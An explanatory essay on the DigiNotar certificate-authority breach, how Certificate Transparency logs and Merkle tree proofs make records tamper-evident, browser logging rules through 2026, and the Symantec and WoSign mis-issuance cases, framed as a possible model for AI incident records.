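# Certificate Transparency and independent witnesses as a model for AI incident records

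## The DigiNotar break-in and the logs the intruder could edit

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that list the certificates websites use to prove their identity. In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued these certificates, and created hundreds of false ones. Investigators could not determine from the company's own records what the intruder had done. Much of Certificate Transparency's design addresses problems the investigators faced, and browser makers required certificate issuers to adopt it over the following years. Similar logs, with outside witnesses who confirm that everyone sees the same record, are a possible model for recording incidents that involve AI systems.

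When a browser opens a secure connection, it must check that the cryptographic key at the other end belongs to the website the user asked for. A certificate is a statement that a key belongs to a named website, signed by a certificate authority (CA), an organisation whose signature browsers accept. Signing uses a private key and a matching public key. The signer computes a hash of the document, a short fingerprint that changes if the document changes at all, and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Only the holder of the private key can produce this signature, and anyone with the public key can check that it fits the document.

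Each maker of a browser or operating system decides which CAs to trust through a root programme. In 2011, browsers generally accepted a certificate for any website from any trusted CA. Google had never asked DigiNotar for a certificate, yet most browsers would accept one that DigiNotar signed for google.com. Anyone who held such a certificate and could also redirect traffic could carry out a man-in-the-middle attack, posing as Google, reading what the user sent and passing it on.

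DigiNotar began in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries. It sold website certificates, "qualified" certificates for legally binding electronic signatures, and certificates for PKIoverheid, the Dutch government's scheme, which vehicle and property registration relied on.

### From the web server to the signing keys

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report of the security company Fox-IT, traces the intruder's first foothold to 17 June 2011. Two of DigiNotar's public web servers ran an outdated version of DotNetNuke, a website management program with known security holes. The intruder placed scripts on them to use as a crude file exchange, moved on to a database server in the office network, and on 1 July reached the secure segment that held the CA servers. That segment had no direct connection to the internet, so the intruder tunnelled in through the other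 machines and worked on the CA servers by remote desktop. The CA servers all belonged to one Windows domain, so a single administrator's password opened every one of them. Prins (2011) judged that password easy to crack in Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*.

DigiNotar kept the CAs' private keys in a separate hardware module, which never released them unencrypted. An employee had to activate each key with a smartcard and a PIN. This protected the keys against theft, but an intruder who controlled a server could still use the module to sign anything while the key was active. Several of the CAs needed their keys active at all times because their software automatically signed lists of revoked certificates.

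The intruder first tried to sign certificates on 2 July and first succeeded on 10 July at 13:05, with a certificate for google.com and all its subdomains. By midnight there were 283 rogue certificates. Another 124 followed on 18 July and 124 more on 20 July, for a total of 531. The names on them included Skype, Facebook, Twitter, the Tor anonymity project, Mozilla's add-ons site, the CIA and Mossad. Hoogstraaten's team could recognise rogue certificates only by such conspicuous names and would have missed any with an ordinary Dutch name, so 531 is a minimum.

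DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July through an automated routine test that staff had just repaired. The test compared issued certificates with the back office's administrative records. The company revoked the certificates it could find and brought in an outside security firm, but did not tell the browser makers. By the end of the month, it believed the matter was closed.

On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran reported a Chrome browser warning on a Google support forum. CISA's *Fraudulent DigiNotar SSL Certificate* (2011) records that Chrome detected what other browsers missed because of certificate pinning, an extra check Google had built into Chrome for the certificates of Google's own sites. DigiNotar had issued the certificate seven weeks earlier and had never revoked it. Staff searched their management software for its serial number and found nothing. To revoke it, they had to create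 a second certificate with the same serial number and revoke that one, which they did on the evening of 29 August.

By then the interception had run for most of a month. Browsers commonly ask the issuing CA whether a certificate is still valid. DigiNotar's server answered "good" for any serial number it did not recognise, as the technical standard of the time prescribed. It gave that answer for the google.com certificate 654,313 times, to 298,140 different internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. A sample of the other addresses contained mostly proxies and other relays that disguise a user's location. Hoogstraaten and colleagues treat the address count as a very rough guide to the number of people, since several users can share an address and some old browsers never made the check. The attacker could probably read the affected users' mail and take over their accounts.

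### What the log files could not show

DigiNotar's firewall logged up to two million entries a day, and investigators used them to reconstruct much of the intruder's route. The records of certificate signing, the activity that mattered most, were less reliable because the intruder could edit them. The service that logged signing ran on the CA servers, where the intruder had full administrative rights, and DigiNotar sent no copy of those logs to a separate machine.

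At 02:13 on 2 July, someone, presumably the intruder, switched off the logging service on the server for qualified and government certificates. The service came back on at 10:12, and there is no record of what the server did in those eight hours. On 11 July, a gap of about six and a half hours followed in the logs of another server, which had just produced 198 rogue certificates.

The databases were no more reliable than the logs. The software kept one database of issued certificates and another of serial numbers. Investigators found the serial number of the google.com certificate only in a deleted copy of the serial number database, which they recovered from the disk. When they compared the 531 log entries with the surviving databases, they found 332 of the certificates. They had one more from the forum post, and knew of the other 198 only from the log entries. Almost all of the missing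 certificates came from DigiNotar Public CA 2025. The log files show that it signed 184 rogue certificates, and nobody has seen any of them except the one the Gmail user posted.

Revocation works by serial number, but the log files recorded the name on each certificate without its number. On four of the eight servers, the investigators also found 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate. Many probably belonged to rogue certificates, but a software fault or an abandoned request could have produced some of them. Since nobody could draw up a list of what to revoke, Fox-IT advised DigiNotar to treat every serial number absent from its back-office records as revoked, and the company's server began doing so on 1 September.

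The CA software signed blocks of its own log files so that a later edit would break the signature. A DigiNotar employee used the same software to check the logs on all the servers, and only two files failed. Both came from the server that had issued most of the rogue certificates. One of them broke off on 20 July, when staff found the machine issuing certificates and shut it down, which may explain why it failed. The files on either side of the eight-hour gap passed. In September 2011 Prins had cited the successful check in favour of the government certificates and added that no log files appeared to be missing from that server, but the final report, eleven months later, describes the gap.

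A valid signature shows that a block has not changed since the software signed it, but not that the software signed a record of every event or that the file on the disk is the latest version. Hoogstraaten and colleagues explain that the intruder could simply have backed up the database and log files, issued several certificates, and then restored the backup. The restored files would be genuine and their signatures presumably valid, but they would contain no record of the new certificates. The investigators never established whether the software would have detected a deleted log file, or whether it could keep issuing certificates while the logging service was off.

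Other records were missing for more ordinary reasons. The hardware module kept its log only briefly and lost it whenever someone turned the device off, which had already happened when Fox-IT arrived. The manufacturer recommended a separate log server, but DigiNotar had none. The main web server's access logs up to 11 July were also gone. DigiNotar said an administrator had most likely deleted them because the disk was full.

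A better check used evidence from outside DigiNotar. Several program files that the government-certificate server used to reach the hardware module had suspicious timestamps from the night of 2 July. The investigators asked the manufacturer, Thales, for the hashes of the original files, and these matched, so the files on the disk were genuine when the investigators checked them. The intruder could still have swapped in altered files and later put the originals back, which would also explain the timestamps.

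### Why all the authorities had to go

A clean log is evidence that no one broke in only if a break-in would have left traces in it. At DigiNotar, an intruder with administrator rights could delete entries, replace files or stop the logging, so a carefully cleaned server would look the same as an untouched one. Hoogstraaten and colleagues therefore inferred nothing from the absence of suspicious entries, and treated even the entries they found as inconclusive.

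Distrusting only the certificates from July 2011 would not have worked either. The CA software may have let an intruder produce a certificate with the same serial number and dates as an earlier, legitimate one, but a different key. Such a certificate would appear to date from before the break-in, so nobody could trust any certificate from an affected authority because of its date. The investigators concluded that every authority DigiNotar managed had to come off the trust lists, except those for CCV, a payments company. DigiNotar said that the CCV smartcard had been in a vault throughout, and the log files showed no activity on that server. An offline record of smartcard use might have cleared other authorities in the same way, but DigiNotar could not produce one.

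The dispute over government certificates shows why this mattered. On 30 August, DigiNotar's parent company, VASCO, called DigiNotar's government business "completely unaffected" in *DigiNotar reports security incident* (2011). The Dutch government's computer emergency team took a similar view, and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, exempted the government certificates when it removed DigiNotar from its root programme. Within days, the government withdrew its assessment and Mozilla withdrew its exemption. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons for the removal: DigiNotar had kept silent for six weeks, nobody could know how many fraudulent certificates existed, and attackers were already using them. The post contrasts DigiNotar with Comodo, another CA, which had suffered a breach earlier that year and reported it at once. That breach produced nine bad certificates,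 according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. Browsers could block them one by one, and Comodo stayed in Mozilla's root programme.

DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September. Its trustee contested the decision of the Dutch telecoms regulator, OPTA, to strike the company from the register of issuers of qualified certificates. The trustee correctly pointed out that nobody had proved any qualified certificate false, and fairly complained of hindsight, since the company's auditors had never raised the lack of central logging as a problem. OPTA's *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar* (2012) rejected the appeal. The regulator held that proof of misuse was irrelevant because, with the servers compromised, forgery could have happened at any moment. This was hard on DigiNotar's customers, but it is difficult to see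 what else a regulator could have decided, since a company that cannot show what it signed cannot clear itself even of things it did not do.

### What a usable record would have needed

Hoogstraaten's team advised firms in this position to move vital logging onto separate machines, if necessary behind a gateway that lets data through in only one direction. That would have made the log files much harder, or impossible, for the intruder to reach. But DigiNotar would still have controlled them, and it had its own reasons to play down the breach. A record meant to settle disputes about a company therefore needs a copy outside that company's control. The Thales hashes and the certificate in the forum post were useful partly because neither the intruder nor DigiNotar could alter them.

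The log also needs an order that nobody can change afterwards. One way to get this is to chain the entries by hash. Each hash covers the new entry and the previous hash, hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ), so the latest hash depends on every earlier entry and on their sequence. Suppose DigiNotar had sent its latest hash to an outsider every hour. An intruder who restored Friday's backup on Sunday could not have left out Saturday's entries and still matched the hashes the outsider received on Saturday. Switching off the logging service would have shown up as a run of missing or unchanging reports. An intruder could still have issued a certificate and erased its entry between two reports, but a shorter interval would have left less time to do so.

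Somebody independent then has to read the entries. Google, Mozilla and the Tor Project each knew which certificates they had ordered and could easily have spotted a false one, but they couldn't see DigiNotar's list. For nine days in July, the only check on that list was DigiNotar's own test, which was broken.

A record with these properties would be tamper-evident, meaning that others can detect an alteration. Tamper-proof is a much stronger standard, which requires that nobody can alter the record at all, and no log file on a machine under an intruder's control can meet it. DigiNotar signed its log files to make them tamper-evident, but this fell short because the record, the signatures and the software that checked them were all in the same place.

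Tamper evidence protects only what someone has entered in a log, and an intruder who can sign certificates can do so without logging them. Certificate Transparency addresses this by having browsers reject any certificate that doesn't come with signed promises from public logs to list it.

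## How Certificate Transparency works

*Certificate Transparency*, published in June 2013 by the Google engineers Laurie, Langley and Kasper, describes public logs that anyone can read and submit certificates to. An operator who removes or changes an entry leaves evidence that outsiders can find. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, issued the document as an experimental protocol, RFC 6962. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, 2021) formally replaced it, but Chrome's and Apple's rules for logs still refer to the first version.

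The logs let a domain's owner find out if a CA has signed a false certificate for that domain, but they can't stop the CA from signing it.

### A tree of eight entries

A simple hash chain, which would have helped at DigiNotar, is tamper-evident but slow to check. To prove that the first of a billion entries belongs to the chain, a log would have to provide every later entry so that the verifier could recompute the latest hash. Certificate Transparency keeps proofs short by arranging the hashes in a Merkle tree.

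A log with eight entries first hashes each entry separately, giving the hashes A to H. It then hashes these in neighbouring pairs, so that AB = hash(1, A, B), and repeats this until one hash is left, the root.

```
                 ABCDEFGH
               /          \
          ABCD              EFGH
         /    \            /    \
       AB      CD        EF      GH
      /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
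     A    B  C    D    E    F  G    H
     1    2  3    4    5    6  7    8
```

The 1 in the formula marks a pair of hashes, and a 0 marks a single entry, so A = hash(0, entry 1). Without these markers, someone could present the joined hashes A and B as a log entry, and its hash would match AB.

Changing any entry changes every hash above it, including the root. The root is 32 bytes however long the log is. The log operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. This signed summary is a checkpoint, which Laurie and colleagues call a signed tree head.

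Suppose a verifier has the checkpoint and a copy of entry 6, and wants to know whether the entry is in the log. The log sends an inclusion proof of three hashes: E, GH and ABCD. The verifier then computes:

1. F = hash(0, entry 6)
2. EF = hash(1, E, F)
3. EFGH = hash(1, EF, GH)
4. root = hash(1, ABCD, EFGH)

If the result equals the root in the checkpoint, entry 6 is in the log. The verifier doesn't have to trust the three hashes, because faking a proof would require the log operator to invent values that still produce the signed root. Nobody knows a practical way to do this for SHA-256, the hash function the logs use.

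The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. A proof for a log of n entries therefore needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. That is 3 hashes for eight entries, 20 for a million and 30 for a billion. Thirty hashes take up 960 bytes.

A consistency proof works on the same tree. Suppose the verifier kept a checkpoint from when the log had four entries and its root was ABCD. The log now has eight entries and sends a single hash, EFGH. The verifier computes hash(1, ABCD, EFGH) and compares the result with the new root. If they match, the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order.

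Suppose the operator has altered entry 3. C changes, so CD changes, and the left half of the tree no longer hashes to ABCD. The new root is built on the altered half, but the verifier still uses the old ABCD from the earlier checkpoint. To pass the check, the operator would have to find a value that, combined with the old ABCD, hashes to the new root, which is as hard as faking an inclusion proof. Deleting one of the first four entries or inserting a new one among them fails for the same reason.

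Four entries is an unusually simple case because four is a power of two, so the old root is a node in the new tree. Going from three entries to eight takes four hashes: C, D, AB and EFGH. The verifier rebuilds the old root from AB and C, then combines the same two hashes with D and EFGH to build the new root. Laurie and colleagues show that a consistency proof never needs more than log₂ n hashes, rounded up, plus one.

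These proofs make the log tamper-evident. An operator can still rewrite the log on its own disk, so it is not tamper-proof, although transparency.dev's introductory guide, *Certificate Transparency*, describes the logs that way.

An operator could still cheat by keeping two trees, letting each grow properly, and showing them to different people, because each group's proofs would check out. Laurie and colleagues expected people to catch such a split view by exchanging checkpoints, which they called gossip, but left the method to a later document. Two conflicting checkpoints signed by the same log would prove misconduct, if somebody compared them.

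### One certificate from request to browser

To get a certificate for example.org, the domain's owner generates a pair of keys and sends the public one to a CA. The CA checks that the applicant controls the domain, for instance by asking them to add a random value to its public DNS records.

A finished certificate normally contains the logs' signed promises, called signed certificate timestamps (SCTs). A log can't sign a promise about a certificate it hasn't received, so the CA first signs a precertificate and sends it to the logs. The precertificate has the same content as the planned certificate, plus a "poison" field that makes browsers reject it. Signing it commits the CA, so a precertificate that breaks the rules counts as mis-issuance even if the CA never issues the final certificate.

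The CA sends the precertificate to several logs. To keep out spam, each log checks that the signatures lead back to a CA on its published list. It stores the whole chain of signatures so that the CA can't later avoid blame. It doesn't check whether the applicant owned example.org.

Each log then returns an SCT at once. Let's Encrypt, a CA that also runs logs, shows a sample reply in its documentation, *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*. The reply is short and consists mainly of an identifier for the log, a timestamp in milliseconds and a signature. The signature covers both the timestamp and the content of the certificate, so nobody can reuse an SCT for another certificate.

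The CA puts the SCTs into the final certificate, signs it and delivers it to the owner, who installs it on the web server as before. Servers can also send SCTs separately while setting up a connection, but few do, because the site's staff must then keep track of which logs browsers accept.

When someone visits the site, the browser checks the CA's signature, as it did in 2011. It then removes the SCTs from the certificate to recover the content that the logs signed. It checks each SCT with the log's public key, taken from a list that the browser maker distributes, and counts the valid SCTs from acceptable logs.

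The browser does all this without contacting a log or checking inclusion proofs, which are for other people to use later. Keeler (2025) explains in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* that Firefox treats the SCTs as extra signatures and so avoids "the complicated Merkle tree stuff".

### The merge delay

An SCT is a promise to add the certificate to the log within a fixed time, called the maximum merge delay. This is usually 24 hours for logs built to RFC 6962, and Apple allows no longer for logs on its list. Apple and Chrome both limit the delay to one minute for a newer log design. The delay lets a CA issue certificates without waiting for the log to rebuild its tree, and gives the log's operator time to repair a fault before missing the deadline.

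The delay is also the longest time that someone can use a mis-issued certificate before it becomes public, if the log works correctly. If browsers had required SCTs in 2011, the DigiNotar intruder would have had to submit the false google.com certificate to logs that DigiNotar did not run. The certificate would have been public within about a day instead of seven weeks, though Google would still have had to look for it.

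But an SCT doesn't prove that the certificate is in the log. The log may break down before adding it. A dishonest operator, or a thief with the log's private key, could sign an SCT and never add the certificate. To check, someone has to wait until the merge delay has passed and then ask for an inclusion proof against a later checkpoint. If the log can't produce one, the SCT becomes signed evidence against the log.

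A browser that made this check directly would reveal to the log which sites its user visits. Laurie and colleagues suggest requesting proofs through a trusted third party, or for a batch of certificates at once. Keeler describes a privacy-preserving check as future work for Firefox.

A reader of the Firefox announcement asked how Mozilla had overcome the objections of Eric Rescorla, a former Mozilla engineer. Keeler summarised the main objection as being that the design was very complicated for relatively weak security in practice, and did not fundamentally disagree, but still thought the system useful. The objection is fair when applied to the browser's own check. An attacker who controlled a CA and held the keys of two accepted logs from different operators could pass that check with a certificate that appears in no log. The Merkle tree helps once somebody has found such a certificate,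 because the logs that signed for it are exposed when their operators cannot produce an inclusion proof.

### Who can detect what

A monitor, which anyone can run, does the most work. It fetches a log's latest checkpoint, checks the signature, downloads all the entries and rebuilds the tree to see whether it gets the same root. Then it waits for the next checkpoint, downloads the new entries and checks that the old ones haven't changed. It also searches the entries for names its customers care about, or for certificates that break technical rules.

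| Party | Task | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA | Checks applicants, signs certificates and submits them to logs | Certificates in its name that are missing from its own records | A false application that passes its checks |
| Log operator | Adds certificates and signs SCTs and checkpoints | Submissions that lead back to no accepted CA | Whether the domain owner asked for a certificate |
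| Monitor | Reads the entries and rebuilds the tree | Suspicious certificates; changes to entries it has already read | Certificates missing from the logs it reads; a split view, if it has only one side |
| Browser | Checks the SCTs that come with a certificate | Missing, invalid or too few SCTs | A log's broken promise; a false certificate with valid SCTs |
| Domain owner | Reads a monitor's alerts or searches the logs | Logged certificates it never ordered | False certificates that no log contains |

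Often only the domain owner knows that a certificate is false. If a CA issues a certificate for example.org to an impostor, the certificate can still be technically valid. Logs and browsers accept it, and a monitor shows it as one more certificate for example.org. If the owner isn't watching, or doesn't act on an alert, the certificate keeps working. An owner who does act usually has to ask the CA to revoke it, and the CA may refuse.

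Outsiders can find other kinds of error without inside knowledge. For example, a researcher can search the logs for certificates with forbidden settings and report the CA that issued them to a root programme. *Certificate Transparency*, a document from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, reports that the logs have exposed problems at a large number of CAs, many of which didn't know about them.

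Open logs reduce privacy because anyone can read the full certificate, including names such as mail.internal.example.com that a company might prefer to keep private. Several proposals would have let domain owners hide part of a name, but Chrome's developers rejected them because an attacker or a bad CA could use the same feature to hide a false certificate. Owners can still keep the names of individual machines out of the logs by getting a wildcard certificate for *.internal.example.com, which covers many machines, or by using a private CA that only the company's own devices trust.

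Somebody also has to check the logs. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* says that Google tests logs at random, both before and after accepting them. Google checks that each log is available, only grows, and looks the same from every point of view. Operators also accept a Google root certificate so that Google can submit test certificates and measure how long the log takes to add them. Google can remove any log from Chrome's list at any time and for any reason. Anyone may run a log, but browser makers decide which logs' SCTs their browsers accept.

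### The browser rules in late 2026

Chrome, Safari and Firefox have nearly the same requirements. The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires SCTs from two different logs if the certificate is valid for 180 days or less, and from three if it is valid for longer. In either case, at least two of the SCTs must come from logs run by different operators.

Mozilla's *SecurityEngineering/Certificate Transparency* gives the same numbers for Firefox, which takes its list of logs from Chrome. Wilson (2021) set out Apple's rule for the company in *Apple's Next CT Policy Update*. The rule uses the same 180-day threshold but counts at most one SCT from each operator for shorter-lived certificates and two for longer-lived ones, so at least two operators must take part here as well.

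Soon, no new certificate will need three SCTs. Encryption Consulting's *Understanding Chrome’s Root Program Policy v1.8* notes that the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on common rules, voted in April 2025 to reduce the maximum certificate lifetime in steps to 200, 100 and then 47 days. Once the limit reaches 100 days, the two-SCT rule will apply to every new certificate.

Requiring SCTs from several logs protects websites as well as their visitors. At least one SCT embedded in the certificate must come from a log that the browser currently accepts, but the others may come from logs it has since retired, provided they signed before the retirement date. A site can therefore usually keep its certificate when one log shuts down. Requiring different operators prevents any single operator from vouching for an unlogged certificate alone. This protection depends on how separate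 the operators are, and Chrome relies partly on each operator's own assertion, made by applying, that it is organisationally independent of the others.

The rules cover only publicly trusted CAs, which are those that a browser or device accepts by default. If a user or an employer adds another CA by hand, its certificates don't need SCTs. Administrators can also turn off the check for particular domains.

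A browser that hasn't received updates also stops checking. Chrome and Firefox stop after ten weeks without a fresh list of logs. Apple devices stop after 60 days, as the Apple engineer Bailey Basile confirmed in reply to Tong (2026), in *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple’s CT Policy*. If an old browser kept checking, it would start rejecting valid certificates because its list would lack the newest logs. Users aren't warned when they lose this protection.

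### How logging became compulsory

Chrome introduced the requirement in stages, starting with extended-validation (EV) certificates, for which a CA checks the organisation's legal identity as well as its control of the name. From 1 January 2015 these had to come with SCTs, according to *Certificate Transparency*, an older copy of Chromium's documentation in Cobalt, another Google browser project. Chrome no longer treated an unlogged certificate as EV, but still opened the site without a warning. In June 2016, a stricter rule followed for a single CA, Symantec.

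On 24 October 2016 Google Chrome announced that it wanted all new publicly trusted certificates to be logged, and it later revised the timetable after comments from CAs and others. The final rule applied to certificates issued after 30 April 2018. According to a US government notice, *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*, enforcement began on 24 July 2018 with Chrome 68. This time Chrome blocked the connection and displayed a full-page warning.

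Apple followed within months. Spann and Basile (2018), in *Apple Program Updates*, announced the requirement for certificates issued after 15 October 2018. Firefox introduced it on desktop computers in version 135, released on 4 February 2025. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026) adds Android from version 145. Before Firefox had the requirement, its users still benefited somewhat because CAs were logging nearly all certificates to satisfy Chrome and Safari. But an attacker who targeted only Firefox users could have used an unlogged certificate.

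For most of this time, no root programme ordered CAs to log anything. Under Chrome's policy, issuing a certificate without enough SCTs is still not mis-issuance, but the certificate will not work in Chrome. This was enough to get CAs to log, because a website owner whose visitors see a warning page complains to the CA or finds another one. Chromium's documentation advises owners to do both. Before the 2018 deadline, virtually all publicly trusted CAs had committed to supporting logging by default.

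Several CAs have since issued certificates that did not meet CT requirements. On 23 April 2021, two days after Apple began to require a third SCT for longer-lived certificates, GlobalSign learned that it had issued some with only two. GlobalSign's *Certificates non-compliant with Apple Certificate Transparency Policy* (2021) reports that connections failed as a result. GoDaddy made a similar mistake that year with tens of thousands of certificates, and SSLMate, a company that monitors the logs, found more faulty certificates in 2025.

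In December 2025, *Ongoing CT Logging Mistakes by CAs* (Ayer, 2025) named eleven CAs whose recent certificates did not work in some browsers because the CAs had used logs that not all browsers yet accepted. One of them, the Chinese CA SHECA, replied the next day that a customer had already complained, and that it had stopped using those logs and replaced some of the certificates. No regulator or root programme had to intervene. But because choosing the wrong logs broke no rule, the CAs had no duty to explain publicly how it happened, and Ayer argued that they should have one.

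The browser check left a gap, because a CA could still issue unlogged certificates for software that didn't ask for SCTs. Since 15 June 2026, Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required every CA in Chrome's root programme to submit each precertificate for a website certificate to at least one log that Chrome recognises before issuing the certificate. The policy only recommends logging the final certificate as well. A CA that doesn't comply risks removal from Chrome's list of trusted CAs, a much heavier penalty than having a few certificates that don't work. The browser check is still the protection that matters against a break-in like DigiNotar's.

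DigiCert, one of the large CAs, used to let customers keep certificates out of the logs if the names on them revealed an unannounced brand or the layout of an internal network. Because of the new rule, it withdrew that option on 1 June 2026 and now directs those customers to private certificates, which browsers don't trust by default.

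## Symantec: a dominant company caught by a public record

The logging rule that Chrome imposed on Symantec in 2016 began with a single log entry. Symantec, an American security company, had bought several of the oldest CAs and sold certificates under brands such as VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust. According to Google, Symantec issued more than 30% of the certificates that were valid in January 2015. Browser makers were able to drop DigiNotar within days, but dropping Symantec would have put warning pages in front of a large part of the web.

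### The google.com precertificate

On 14 September 2015, Symantec's Thawte brand signed an EV precertificate for google.com and www.google.com that Google had never requested. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reported four days later that Google had found it in the logs. Symantec explained that it came from an internal test. The precertificate was valid for only one day and Google had no reason to think users were at risk, but Chrome blocked its key.

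Symantec itself had logged the precertificate as part of the test. Chrome required logging only for EV certificates at the time, so the same mistake with an ordinary certificate might well have gone unnoticed.

Symantec dismissed three employees and admitted in a published report that it had issued 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. The certificates covered five organisations, including Google and the browser maker Opera. Google then checked the logs again. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, wrote that "a few minutes of work" had turned up several more questionable certificates. On 12 October, after another internal audit, Symantec announced that it had found 164 more certificates for 76 domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

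The 164 certificates for registered domains were the more serious group, because a false certificate for a registered domain can help someone impersonate a real website. Unregistered domains have no website to impersonate, and industry rules had allowed some test certificates for them until April 2014. Mozilla blocked the 164 in Firefox but did not consider the others risky enough to block.

Symantec found most of these certificates in its own records. The few examples that showed its first report was incomplete came from the logs. Opera's *Misissued certificates* gives a total of 2,647, of which Symantec found 2,645 only after people asked questions about public information.

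Outsiders also used the logs to check Symantec's corrections. Symantec had written that its test certificates never left its laboratory, and had mentioned only the google.com certificate as appearing in the logs. Mozilla's Kathleen Wilson (2015) opened a public discussion titled *Symantec Test Cert Misissuance Incident*. Rob Stradling, an engineer at the rival CA Comodo, joined it and looked up the serial numbers on Symantec's list. He counted 184 certificates where there should have been 164, and found several of them in the logs. Comodo's own scans of the web had found two of the listed certificates in use on public servers, in 2011 and 2013. Symantec replied two weeks later that it had issued those two properly, so they evidently did not belong on its list of bad certificates.

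At the end of October, Sleevi set out Google's demands. From 1 June 2016, Symantec had to log every new certificate, or Chrome might show warning pages. An outside auditor also had to check that employees could not have obtained the private keys of test certificates, and that Symantec's internal audit logs were reasonably protected from alteration and deletion. DigiNotar had failed to protect its logs this way, and Symantec's account of its testing also depended on records it controlled. Mozilla made much the same demands, but Firefox did not yet check for SCTs, so it could not enforce the logging rule itself.

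### Andrew Ayer's search

On 19 January 2017 Andrew Ayer, the owner of SSLMate, published a list of about 270 suspicious certificates from several CAs. Ayer found them by searching the logs for certificates containing the words "test" or "example". Some were for example.com, a domain held by ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names. ICANN told Ayer it had not authorised them, according to iTnews' *Symantec in another bogus digital certs blunder* (2017).

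Symantec established that 127 of the certificates were its own, all issued by CrossCert, a South Korean partner that checked applicants and issued certificates on Symantec's behalf. A breakdown published a week later shows that 106 of them were issued in July 2016 or later, after Google's logging order had taken effect (Symantec, 2017). That order, the first penalty, had therefore probably made much of the evidence for the second available to Ayer.

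Symantec's software had flagged most of the recent orders because they contained the word "test", but CrossCert's managers overrode the warnings. Symantec had no process for reviewing overrides. These details came from Symantec's internal records because a public log shows which certificates a CA signed but not how it checked the applicants.

CrossCert's auditors had missed the problem. Medin (2017), in *Symantec Response T*, explained for Symantec that all 127 certificates dated from before June 2012 or after June 2016, while the latest audits covered the year to June 2016. Symantec also discovered that, to save money, CrossCert had reduced the number of issuing CAs the auditors sampled, and that the auditors had not mentioned this in their report. Ayer's search, by contrast, covered any certificate in the logs, whatever its date, and CrossCert had no say in its scope.

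### 127 certificates or 30,000

On 23 March 2017, Google's Chrome team announced that an investigation that began with 127 mis-issued certificates had grown to cover "at least 30,000". Symantec called Google's statements "exaggerated and misleading" in a reply quoted in CircleID's *Google to Distrust Symantec-Issued Certificates Amid Misuse*. It also complained that Google had singled it out when several CAs had made similar mistakes.

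The figure of 30,000 roughly matches all the active certificates that Symantec's partners had issued. Four companies, CrossCert, Certisign, Certsuperior and Certisur, could issue website certificates in Symantec's name. In April, Symantec gave Mozilla the number of active certificates for each, and these add up to 31,489. Nobody had shown that 30,000 certificates were false, but Google argued that Symantec had supervised the partners so poorly that nobody could rely on their checks.

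The evidence for this came mainly from audits. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a list of findings whose accuracy Symantec confirmed, describes Certsuperior's audit as "particularly dreadful". Poorly trained staff were issuing certificates over an insecure network, and people without clearance had access to the system. Certisur had never had the type of audit required for website certificates. The public logs were little help here and could not even show how many certificates the partners had issued, because nothing in a certificate distinguished a partner's work from Symantec's own.

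Symantec refused to revoke all the partners' certificates, arguing that this would disrupt customers without a clear security reason. It rechecked them instead. By April it had reviewed 4,316 Certsuperior certificates. It found errors in 228 of these, about 5%, and revoked those 228. The errors it listed were misspelt company names, outdated place names and missing documents. But for every partner except CrossCert, the recheck relied on the partner's own records, which Mozilla thought might be unreliable given the state of the audits.

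A CA's signature is supposed to mean that somebody competent checked the applicant, and Symantec could not show that this had happened for the 30,000 certificates. Symantec was right that the count was misleading if readers took it to mean 30,000 false certificates, but Google's case did not depend on that many being false.

### Removing trust in stages

Under Google's first proposal, Chrome would have reduced the maximum lifetime it accepted for Symantec certificates from 33 months to nine over six releases. It would also have stopped displaying Symantec's Extended Validation (EV) certificates as EV for at least a year. Qualys' *Google and Mozilla are Deprecating Existing Symantec Certificates* (2017) described the proposal as likely to paralyse the company.

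After four months of negotiation, Google settled on a milder plan. Symantec would have another CA issue its certificates while it rebuilt its own systems. Symantec chose DigiCert, then decided to sell it the whole certificate business instead of rebuilding.

Under Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Chrome 66, due in April 2018, would reject old certificates issued before 1 June 2016, and Chrome 70, due that October, would reject the rest. Google's logging order had taken effect on 1 June 2016, so apart from EV certificates, the first group were ones Symantec had never been obliged to log. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes this group as the most at risk. Google announced the plan in September 2017, giving owners of the first group about seven months to replace their certificates and owners of the rest about 13 months, much longer than DigiNotar's customers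 had.

### WoSign's Sunday certificates

While Symantec was under its first penalty, the logs helped expose a different kind of offence, the backdating of certificates. The CA chooses a certificate's start date, and nothing in the signature shows whether it is true. Because the hash function SHA-1 was no longer secure, the industry's rules banned new SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016, and browsers enforced the ban by rejecting any with a start date after 2015. A CA could evade this check by giving a new certificate a start date in December 2015.

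In July 2016, a researcher was testing an automated service run by StartCom, an Israeli CA. The researcher changed one setting in the request and obtained SHA-1 certificates dated 20 December 2015 from a different company, the Chinese CA WoSign. Mozilla's investigators then searched public archives of certificates, to which WoSign had contributed. Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* reports 62 WoSign certificates with that date, including two from the researcher's test.

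The 62 certificates were dated 20 December 2015, a Sunday, with start times spread over the full 24 hours. WoSign otherwise issued this type of certificate almost entirely during office hours on Chinese working days, with a visible dip at lunchtime. The investigators thought it much more likely that someone had changed the dates than that WoSign's staff had worked all day and night on a Sunday.

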